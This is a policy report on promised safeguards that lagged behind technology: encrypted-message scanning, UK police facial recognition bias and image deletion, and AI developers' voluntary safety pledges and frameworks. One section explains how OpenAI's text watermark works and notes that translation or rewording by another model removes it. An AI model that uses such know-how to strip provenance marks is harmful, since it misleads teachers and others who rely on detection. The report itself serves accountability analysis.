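Child-protection organisations have strong reasons for wanting a tool that can scan encrypted messages. IWF's *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* cites a Finnish survey of more than 30,000 people who view or share such material. Many said they chose encrypted apps because they thought they were less likely to be caught, and 37 per cent said they had first contacted children through such apps. Scanning for images would not detect a first contact made in text, but it could make the apps less attractive to people who trade images. Terre des Hommes, a children's charity, says developers build detection technology to minimise intrusion on privacy.

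Messaging companies have the engineers to develop such tools but little commercial reason to, since many users would object. A legal power could change that, and some laws deliberately require technology that does not yet exist. The Challenge Fund showed that a small amount of money can produce prototypes in five months. PUBLIC estimated that 40 to 80 developers would apply in each accreditation period, although that figure includes tools for public posts and terrorist content.

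It is too early to say that the British power has failed to spur development, because developers had no final standard to aim for until September 2026. But existing tools suggest that it would help more with some problems than others. Engineers can already match known images accurately, and Ofcom's November rules extend that technique to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. More money and better training data would probably improve the detection of new images too.

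It is hard to see how engineers could guarantee that a scanner on every phone will only ever look for child abuse material. Parliament could put the list of hashes under independent supervision and forbid other uses, which would be a stronger safeguard than a company's assurance. But a later Parliament could repeal those limits when the scanner was already on everyone's phone.

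## Police facial recognition: promised deletion of images and promised correction of bias

British police use facial recognition software to search about 19 million custody images, the photographs officers take when they detain someone at a police station. They make some 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. Many of the images show people who were never convicted.

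The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, has answered two objections to this database by promising safeguards. Critics objected that it held innocent people's pictures, and ministers said a future computer system would delete them automatically. When tests showed that the software wrongly matched Black and Asian people far more often than white people, ministers pointed to a replacement algorithm. Police forces were still waiting for both the system and the algorithm in early December 2026.

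### Templates, scores and thresholds

Face search software turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar templates. The software compares a new photograph's template with every stored template and scores each pair for similarity. It then returns the stored photographs that score above a threshold, best match first.

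In a retrospective search, police compare a picture obtained after a crime, often from a security camera or a doorbell, with custody images. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* explains that live facial recognition scans people as they walk past a camera and compares them with a watchlist of people the police want to find.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested Cognitec's software, which the national database uses. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes searches of about 180,000 images using pictures of 401 volunteers. In 3,513 searches the database held another picture of the same person, and in 3,914 it did not, so any result from those was wrong.

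| Threshold | Misses the right person, if present | Returns a wrong person, if the right one is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

A high threshold misses some people who are in the database, and a low one returns strangers. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But detectives do not know in advance whether a suspect is in the database, and without a threshold the software returns somebody even when the suspect is not there.

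Police searches are harder than the test because the volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and the real database is about 100 times larger, with many more lookalikes. If each extra image added the same independent chance of a false match, the 0.2 per cent rate at a threshold of 0.85 would become 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁶, or about 19 per cent. Real errors are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates why a rate measured on a small database may not hold for a large one.

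### Deletion "when this was possible"

In 2012 the High Court ruled that London's Metropolitan Police had acted unlawfully by keeping unconvicted people's images under its retention policy. The policy followed a national code of practice, as the Home Office's *Custody Image Review* (2017) acknowledges, so the ruling mattered well beyond London. The court gave the force time to revise its policy, but said the work should take "months, not years".

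The Home Office took more than four and a half years to publish that review. By July 2016 the national database held over 19 million custody images, 16 million of them searchable by face, according to Police Professional's *Forces must delete 'innocent' people's custody photos*. Amber Rudd, the home secretary, told Parliament that unconvicted people could apply to have their images deleted. Police would normally have to agree unless they needed the image and had "an exceptional reason" to keep it (Biometric Update's *UK police told to remove images of innocent people from police database*).

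The database did not link images to criminal records, so nobody could pick out the unconvicted people. Officials explained in the *Custody Image Part 1 Discussion Paper*, which Privacy International (2020) published, that this had limited the review's ability to recommend automatic deletion.

If a clerk needed ten minutes to trace the outcome of each case, checking 19 million images by hand would have taken about 1,900 working years. That workload is a reason to start with the newest images. The Home Office could have required forces to record the outcome with each new image, which would at least have stopped the backlog from growing.

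In May 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called the lack of automatic deletion of custody images unacceptable, because unconvicted people might not know they could apply to have their images deleted. They also had less protection than people who had given DNA or fingerprints. Police Professional's *Lack of automatic custody image deletion 'unacceptable'* reported that a planned computer system might help to automate deletion.

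A year later, in May 2019, officials were still working out when automatic deletion might be possible. The *Custody Image Part 3 Update Paper*, an official update from that month that Privacy International (2020) also published, records that a minister was writing to tell the committee that automatic deletion would come "when this was possible". In July the committee complained that progress had stalled and called for a moratorium on live facial recognition until Parliament had passed a law to govern it.

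The minister's promise was an aspiration, because it had no date, specification or penalty. It is also good evidence of reliance, since the government could have required deletion sooner but offered Parliament the future system instead. But the promise probably did not cause the delay. The police valued the images, and the cost of sorting them would have been a strong objection even without the promise.

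In February 2023 Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics commissioner, told another parliamentary committee that the Home Office was still saying the database had no bulk deletion capability (Computer Weekly). The commissioner also found that 11 of 17 forces inspected over two years did not review and delete custody images unless someone asked, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police are unlawfully storing personal data of suspects after they're cleared*.

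The rules were much the same in April 2026. Sarah Jones (2026), the policing minister, said in a written answer, *Police Custody: Photographs*, that forces should keep images only where necessary and that people could apply for deletion. She also said a new legal framework would cover retention. Since 2016 the number of images searchable by face has grown from 16 million to about 19 million. That total includes images of people with convictions, and some people appear more than once, so it does not measure how many images the police should have deleted.

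### False matches by ethnicity

The laboratory's tests also showed that the software's error rate differed greatly by the ethnicity of the person in the submitted picture. The table gives, for each group, the share of searches that returned a wrong person when the right one was not in the database.

| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
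| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a setting of 0.80, the rate for Asian people was 100 times the rate for white people. That ratio is imprecise because the white rate was so low that its standard error was as large as the rate itself. At 0.70, the rate for Black people was about four times the white rate. The gap is real at both settings, but no single multiple describes it well.

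A threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software was still more accurate for some groups than others. It found 98 per cent of the Asian people in the database, 91 per cent of the white people and 87 per cent of the Black people.

A false match puts a stranger at risk, usually someone from the same demographic group as the person in the submitted picture, because the search returns the stranger's custody image. The laboratory estimated which groups these strangers would come from if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. White men would account for about 69 per cent of the searches but, at a threshold of 0.70, 29 per cent of the top-ranked wrong matches. Asian men would account for 7 per cent of the searches and 27 per cent of those matches.

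In its summary, the Home Office described the problem much more mildly, writing that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups in its results. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, refused to say what threshold police used. But the summary put the software's success rate at police settings at over 99 per cent, and in the laboratory's results the rate reached 99 per cent only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the ethnic differences were already large.

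### A threshold raised and lowered again

Officials knew about the bias long before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that Home Office tests in 2022 had found more false matches for women than for men and differences between racial groups. In the winter of 2023, the Home Office commissioned more thorough work from the laboratory, alongside a plan to increase face searching significantly. According to *Police: Biometrics*, a written answer by Jones (2026), the Home Office received the initial findings in March 2024, ministers learned of the bias that October, and the final report arrived in April 2025.

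The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025, about 20 months after it first received them. Emily Keaney, deputy head of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said her office had learned of the bias only the week before. She called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office (ICO, *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

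Police chiefs learned of the findings in September 2024, and their council ordered a higher threshold, a safeguard that needed no new technology. The following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, it reversed the order. Wilding and Boffey found in the council's documents that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500.

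The forces' complaint was reasonable, because blurred pictures tend to score lower even when the match is correct, so the higher threshold would have hidden some genuine suspects. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but complained of damage to "operational effectiveness". Nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct, and without that figure the chiefs could not tell how much effectiveness they had lost.

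Meanwhile, in 2025 the police inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face search and to check available databases before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). Nothing public shows that the inspectors knew about the laboratory's findings at the time.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office chose software from Idemia to replace Cognitec's, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it with the same pictures. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's own scale, every search for a person in the database found the right person, and searches for people not in it returned nobody.

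So this promised safeguard had passed an independent test, which Arkin's governor and the British message-scanning prototypes never did. The date kept moving, though:

| Date of statement | What the Home Office said |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Operational testing would start "early next year"; it expected the algorithm to be in use in 2026 |
| March 2026 | Police would test it "in the coming months" |
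| November 2026 | Forces could roll it out "from next year" |

The Home Office therefore no longer expects to meet its original date of 2026, and "from next year" sets no deadline for the replacement. It may have had another option besides the old algorithm in the meantime. The police database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, although the company had reached version 5.9 and said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. US regulators have already taken action against a face recognition company over this kind of vendor claim, but the Home Office could have had the newer version tested too.

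The new algorithm's fairness also depends on its settings. At settings below the range in which it performed perfectly, the laboratory found more false matches for younger people. At settings well above that range, the algorithm identified Black women less often than Black men. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that police can consider changing the settings later "as a matter of operational policy". A force with blurred pictures and too few leads could therefore press for a lower threshold, as forces did in 2024.

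The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the home secretary, asked whether police would have to stay within the fair settings. In a written answer that month, Jones said the Home Office "does not issue guidance on setting algorithm thresholds". A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the council's behalf. By November the Home Office was describing the algorithm as "without bias", without mentioning its settings.

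### Training and human checks

Ministers relied on a second safeguard, human review, while the old algorithm stayed in use. A trained operator and an investigator must look at every possible match, treat it as intelligence rather than evidence, and find other evidence before acting. Jones told Parliament that these checks had "always been in place". Like Uber's backup drivers, they depend on people to catch the software's errors before someone is harmed.

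By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the council's documents. Three months later, the civil rights group Liberty (2026) responded to the wrongful arrest of Alvi Choudhury, who was falsely matched to a burglary that the Guardian reported had happened 100 miles away. *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See* (2026), written by a solicitor, uses the case to urge people to have their custody images deleted. The promise to delete images therefore bears on the promise to correct bias, because a search cannot return someone whose photograph is no longer in the database.

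In November 2026, inspectors reviewing the human checks reported that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and some acted on matches without enough further enquiry. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match, which led to "inappropriate investigative action", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept images they should have deleted. These findings do not give an error rate, but they undermine the assurance that the checks protected people while the replacement was pending.

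American agencies have had a similar problem. In September 2023 the US Government Accountability Office reported that all seven law enforcement agencies it reviewed in the justice and homeland security departments had started using outside face search services without requiring any training. The agencies with records had made about 63,000 searches between October 2019 and March 2022, about 60,000 of them before a training requirement was in place. The FBI had told its own officials that certain staff must take training, but in practice only recommended it. Of the 196 staff who used the service, 10 had completed the course. Four of the seven agencies had no civil rights and civil liberties policy for face recognition. The auditors counted searches and training records, so their figures don't measure how many people the agencies misidentified.

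### More vans, and a law to follow

The police have a strong case for keeping the technology. Phillip Thompson admitted 79 burglaries after a retrospective facial recognition search identified him. Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, argues that both live and retrospective searches are effective at catching suspects, and cites the Metropolitan Police's annual report on live facial recognition. In the year to September 2025, the force credited its live cameras with 962 arrests. The cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced 10 false alerts, or about one for every 300,000 faces. Eight of the ten involved Black people, though ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups.

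A trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than a year earlier. The Home Office gives no comparison with similar areas, so the cameras may explain only part of the fall or none.

Live facial recognition does not share the national database's bias problem in the same form, because it uses different software and a far smaller watchlist. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, on the police website, reports that earlier tests for the Metropolitan and South Wales forces found settings with no statistically significant differences between groups. Mistakes still affect people. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, told reporters that police detained him for 30 minutes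 after a live camera misidentified him, and he took the Metropolitan Police to court.

The main promised safeguard for live cameras is a law. The government began a consultation on new legislation on 4 December 2025, the day it published the bias results. Jones (2025) told Parliament in *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* that the government wanted to support the technology's adoption "with a clearer legal framework". Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026) reported that in January 2026, before any new law was in place, the government announced large investments in facial recognition, including 40 more vans with live cameras and £26 million for the national system that will use the Idemia algorithm. The government has since put the cost of tripling the number of vans at £11 million.

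The human rights committee asked in March whether wider use should wait for the new law, since Jones herself had called the existing rules "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand". The government did not wait. It maintained that police already had a legal basis for using the cameras, and waiting would have let some wanted people go free. Police use of facial recognition also had public support. In Home Office research, 64 per cent of people supported it and 11 per cent opposed it, according to POST, Parliament's science advisers.

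Official papers leave little doubt that ministers used the promised fixes as reasons not to stop police using facial recognition. Five days after the bias results came out, the Green peer Jenny Jones told the House of Lords that police should stop using the algorithm "until it can be improved" (Parallel Parliament, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2025). In the same debate, the minister, Lord Hanson, pointed to the consultation and the coming inspection (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In a written answer a few days later, Sarah Jones listed the new algorithm as action the government had "already taken". When a peer asked in March 2026 about pausing the technology, Hanson again referred to the consultation (*Police: Biometrics*, 2026).

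The promised fixes are less likely to have caused the decision to carry on. Police chiefs lowered the threshold again in October 2024 because they wanted more leads, more than a year before ministers publicly offered the replacement as an answer. The promises made that choice easier to defend once it became public.

In July 2026 Lord Foster, who chairs the Lords justice committee, also pressed the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, about the delay to legislation, asking "why it's all taking so long", according to Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* (2026). The government published its plans on 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases, the body could seek a court injunction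 to stop a force from using the technology. The government also wants to require independent tests for bias.

The police could not cancel an injunction on their own, and neither of the earlier promises carried such a consequence. But when the Home Office announced the plans, it set no date for the bill and no limit on how far error rates may differ between groups. If the bill also sets a deadline for deleting unconvicted people's images, the police will still need a database that can separate those images from the rest.

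## AI developers' safety pledges and the rules they stood in for

British ministers answered critics of police facial recognition by promising a future law. For the most powerful AI models, governments accepted promises from the developers and presented them as a way to manage the risks until there were laws. Some of these promises included dates or numbers, so it is possible to check whether the developers kept them.

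### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models for dangers, with help from outside experts
- share information about risks with governments and each other
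- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society, such as discrimination
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

An outsider can check some of these pledges, such as whether a company pays people who report flaws. Others are too vague to test, such as a commitment to "advancing privacy". None had a deadline or a penalty, so they were weaker than the carmakers' braking pledge, which at least had a date and a test.

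The promises were also narrower than the announcement suggested. The fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes "robust technical mechanisms to ensure that users know when content is AI-generated". The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers only audio and visual content. It applies only to models that are more powerful than any then available and that a company introduces after developing a watermarking system. The text sets no deadline for developing one, so a company could postpone marking any content by taking longer to develop the system.

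The administration presented the pledges as a step toward law, calling them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". When the second group joined, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as an "important bridge to government action". The White House relied on the pledges to cover the period before regulation, but there is little sign that they delayed President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed in October 2023, about three months after the first pledges. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The pledges outlasted it because the companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

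### Seoul and the British decision to wait

The next set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, had a deadline. Sixteen companies signed them with the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Most of the large American developers signed, as did Mistral of France, Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The number of signatories later rose to 20.

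Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would manage severe risks, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. If the company could not bring the risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

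Anyone could check whether a framework existed by the deadline, but each company decided what its framework contained and could meet the deadline while committing to very little. Under the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company is to seek input from governments "as appropriate" but sets its own thresholds and assesses whether a model has crossed them. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish their reasons.

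Many of the promised frameworks did not arrive on time. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the original signatories had failed to meet every part of the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Late that year, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI testing organisation METR, linked to frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having broken the promise. The agreement contained no penalties, so none of them faced one.

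Britain relied on such pledges more openly than the United States did. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) said that an approach which included "voluntary measures on developers" was "right today". It accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, but said Britain would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", because rules written before anyone properly understood the risks could soon be out of date. That was a fair concern in a field changing so quickly, but the government set no date or test for when it would understand the risks well enough.

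At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the magazine asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary pledges were enough, given these problems, and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that "the agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves", though those agreements were also voluntary.

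This is strong evidence that the government relied on the pledges, but weaker evidence that they caused the delay. The government had already chosen a light approach in a March 2023 white paper, before any of the pledges were made.

### Scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first comprehensive check of the 2023 pledges. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for public evidence dated up to the end of 2024 and gave a point on a question only if they found enough. Two researchers scored every answer separately, then the whole team settled any disagreements.

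The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September 2023.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average both as 17 per cent and as 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure is possible. There were three questions worth one point each, so the other five companies could have earned at most two points each. That is 10 of the 48 points available, or 20.8 per cent. The next-lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding reports of flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

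Companies scored highest on marking audio and images, averaging 92 per cent, but half of them made no models that generate either and passed almost automatically. The eight that did averaged 84 per cent. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. A company may have excellent security but prefer not to describe it. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as compliance. The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, about a quarter, partly because the commitments were worded so ambiguously. They were using the same evidence and the same rubric, so a company and a regulator could easily disagree too.

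Assessments in 2026 have been harsher, though they are also broader. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, some of which concern things that no company had promised. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received Cs, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On the index's scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3, the nine companies average about 1.3, or a D+. The weakest area was "existential safety", which includes plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people. Six companies got an F in it, and none did better than a D+.

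Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalised companies that release their models openly, whose customers can add their own safety controls. A different panel might have given higher grades, but the finding that developers had weakened specific pledges depends much less on the graders' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

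*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the laboratories' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six measures and "strained" on the other two. Its main criticism is that the laboratories define safety, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made one of the few promises that included a number. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team's work 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Compute is the processing power AI researchers need for experiments, and it is usually scarce.

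In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never allocated the promised compute. According to Quartz, the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors, and the team's budget never came close to 20 per cent. Tech Brew reported that the New Yorker in 2026 put the team's share of compute at about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

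Even this promise was less precise than it looked. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and its total was growing quickly. Suppose it had secured 100 units by then, so that the team was due 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the company was soon using 250 units a year, those 5 units would be 2 per cent of its current compute. A share of 1 to 2 per cent could therefore be close to the promised pace or far below it, depending on what the percentage measures. OpenAI could have resolved this by publishing the number of units. The people Fortune spoke to had no doubt that the team got less than OpenAI had promised.

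OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about the missing compute. It planned to fold the team into its broader research efforts, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Other staff may have continued some of the work, but spreading it across the company made it impossible for outsiders to track the 20 per cent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told the New Yorker that the company would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The four-year period runs until July 2027, so OpenAI could still supply the compute, though no longer to the team it created to use it.

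No government is known to have based a decision on this pledge. This report includes it because it had a number and a time limit, but these were not enough when outsiders had no way to measure the result.

### The watermark that stayed in the laboratory

The clearest case of a safeguard that was developed but not released is OpenAI's method for marking text written by ChatGPT, its chatbot. OpenAI did not break a promise, because the White House commitments cover only audio and visual content and the company had set no date for marking text.

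A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, then choosing one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A watermark replaces the random choice with one that only looks random. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, described a method in 2022:

1. A secret key and the last few words of the text together give each candidate word a number *r* between 0 and 1.
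2. If the model gave a word probability *p*, the software computes *r*^(1/*p*) and picks the word with the highest result. Each word still has probability *p* of being picked, so the text reads normally.
3. To check a text, someone with the key recalculates *r* for every word and adds up −ln(1 − *r*).

In human-written text, each word adds 1 to the score on average. In watermarked text, a word adds 1.5 on average when the model chose between two equally likely options. Over 400 such words, human text would score about 400, with a standard deviation of 20, and watermarked text about 600. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The method works poorly on short passages, and also on predictable ones, because the watermark doesn't raise the score where only one word could come next.

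In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's text-watermarking tool had been ready for about a year and that internal documents put its accuracy at 99.9 per cent. OpenAI replied that the watermark survived light paraphrasing but people could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried that the tool could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

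Both objections are reasonable. Rewording replaces the words that carry the signal, so the tool would mostly catch people who hadn't tried to hide their use of ChatGPT. Catching them would still have helped many teachers, and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the tool. The Journal reported that nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less if it marked its text and a rival did not. A law requiring every developer to mark text would have removed that disadvantage, though rewording could still have removed the signal.

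### Media Manager and British copyright law

In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let writers, artists and other owners tell the company which works were theirs and whether it could train models on them. The tool would recognise copyrighted text, images, sound and video. OpenAI said it aimed to have it in place by 2025.

OpenAI had not released the tool when the year began, and it does not appear to have done so since. A spokesperson told TechCrunch in August 2024 that the tool was still in development, but the company does not seem to have explained publicly why it missed the date. The tool was hard to build because it had to recognise altered copies, like the copyright filters discussed earlier, and also establish who owned each work.

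This mattered beyond OpenAI because the British government was planning a law that needed tools of this kind. In December 2024 it began a consultation on copyright and AI. Its preferred option would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out, and would require them to disclose more about their training data. The opt-out was the safeguard that would make the copyright exception acceptable to authors and musicians, who would need the technology to use it.

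The existing opt-out methods were crude. Website owners could use a file called robots.txt to request that automated programs not copy some or all of a site. This works only if the program follows the request, and it applies to web addresses rather than works, so a photographer can block copying from her own site but not from the newspaper site that published her picture. Artists could also use an OpenAI form to ask the company to exclude particular images from future training. Neither method could remove a work from a model already trained on it.

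The government did not base its proposal on Media Manager in particular, and it asked in the consultation how an opt-out could work. OpenAI had announced an opt-out tool less than a year earlier, but it opposed the policy in its response to the consultation. It favoured a broad exception and argued against requiring opt-outs, saying they had been difficult to implement elsewhere, including in the EU.

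Only about 3 per cent of respondents backed the government's preferred option. The respondents were not a representative sample, since many were creators with a strong interest in the outcome, but the opposition spread to Parliament, which required ministers to report on the issue. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option. Unlike the ministers who kept using facial recognition while they waited for a better algorithm, the government had not yet changed copyright law when it became clear that the safeguard was missing, so it could drop the plan easily.

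### Stronger safeguards before stronger models

The frameworks that developers promised in Seoul mostly consist of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, a model that substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, must meet a standard called ASL-3. The standard covers both safeguards against misuse and the security of the model's weights.

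The main weakness of most promised safeguards is that the hazard arrives before they do. An if-then commitment addresses this by making the release of the dangerous model the deadline for the safeguard, so developers don't have to forecast when that release will happen.

Some of the promised safeguards shipped on time. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI introduced stronger protections against biological misuse with its ChatGPT agent. Both companies acted before they had proof of the danger, as a cautious framework would require. However, in the month before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. The Opus 4 safeguards met this lower standard.

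*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Nine of the 12 scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 per cent, because companies described research they hoped to do instead of protections they would install.

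Nuclear power had decades to develop its standards, so low scores were to be expected. But a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which suggests that most companies could do much better by adopting practices already in use. The study assessed only what companies had written, and their actual practice may be more or less careful.

Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of some frameworks:

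| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts will test safeguards | No commitment to outside tests of safeguards |
| xAI, same revision | Will notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research: for example, double the 2020–2024 rate | "Substantially accelerating" progress, with no figure |
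| Google DeepMind, same revision | No allowance for competitors' risks | May weigh how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Will pause if safeguards are not ready, whatever others do | No promise to pause alone |

The last and most important change came in February 2026. Anthropic's original policy had promised to pause training or deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The company now argued that a unilateral pause would do little for safety if less careful competitors continued, and might let them set the technology's direction. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its revision at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for theirs.

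The argument is serious because if one of five companies close to building the same dangerous system stops, the world may be only slightly safer, and the company that stopped loses its influence. But this was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and an unconditional pledge was valuable because it would hold even when competitors did not stop. Anthropic could also point out that the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. By that measure, it followed the procedure, but it still dropped one of the main protections that governments had welcomed.

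The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers accused the industry of moving the goalposts. Several frameworks now depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold, for instance, applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a threat possible, so a dangerous model might not trigger it if a competitor's model could do the same harm. If every company may match the least careful one, a single company can lower the standard for all of them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, replies that fixed thresholds would put careful companies at a disadvantage. Both points support a rule that applies to every developer.

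### From pledges to duties

Some of these pledges have since become legal duties. The EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks". A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, and supplying the EU's AI Office with a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

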